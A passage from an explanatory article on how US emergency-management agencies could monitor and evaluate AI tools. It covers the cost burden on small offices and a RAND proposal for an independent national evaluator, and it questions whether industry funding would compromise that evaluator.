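Agencies could also require logs and performance reports in vendor contracts. About 41% of US states had adopted AI-specific procurement terms in 2025, according to a survey that Jensen and colleagues cite. That figure doesn't show whether the terms cover monitoring, and local agencies often buy software under different rules.

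### The cost objection and RAND's proposed evaluator

Small agencies can reasonably object that they lack the money and staff for all this. Barr and colleagues recommend drift detection, a register of model versions, separate test environments and staged updates, which would be a lot of work for an emergency office with one or two employees. Jensen and colleagues describe funding and staffing as the most persistent obstacles to adopting AI. Technical staff often work for the wider local government and also support other departments. Only 3% of state offices provide AI resources to local or tribal emergency offices.

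A small office could still do a basic version by recording the number of alerts each day in a spreadsheet, noting when staff overrule the tool and practising without it twice a year. But it would have too few emergencies to measure how often the tool fails. More money would not solve this, so agencies have to combine their results.

Jensen and colleagues propose a national body to do some of this work, modelled on *Consumer Reports*, the US magazine that tests household products. It would publish independent evaluations, buyers' guides and template contract terms, and run pilot projects. They point to the Department of Homeland Security's SAVER programme, which already assesses emergency responders' equipment and reports what is available and how it performs. The US National Research Council recommended a similar body for disaster technology in 2007, but Jensen and colleagues found no equally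 prominent one for AI.

The proposal would spare thousands of agencies from repeating the same tests, and a central evaluator could afford joint tests with real operators. But RAND calls it a "readiness and adoption accelerator" and suggests that technology companies help fund it. A body that promotes AI products with their makers' money may be reluctant to publish bad results. The evaluator would be more credible if it had independent funding and had to publish every evaluation.

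A national evaluator also couldn't test each county's network, data and staffing, so agencies would still need their own exercises. Its results could go out of date quickly because vendors release new model versions and customers change their instructions to the model. The evaluator would have to identify the version and settings covered by each evaluation and repeat the main tests after a major update.
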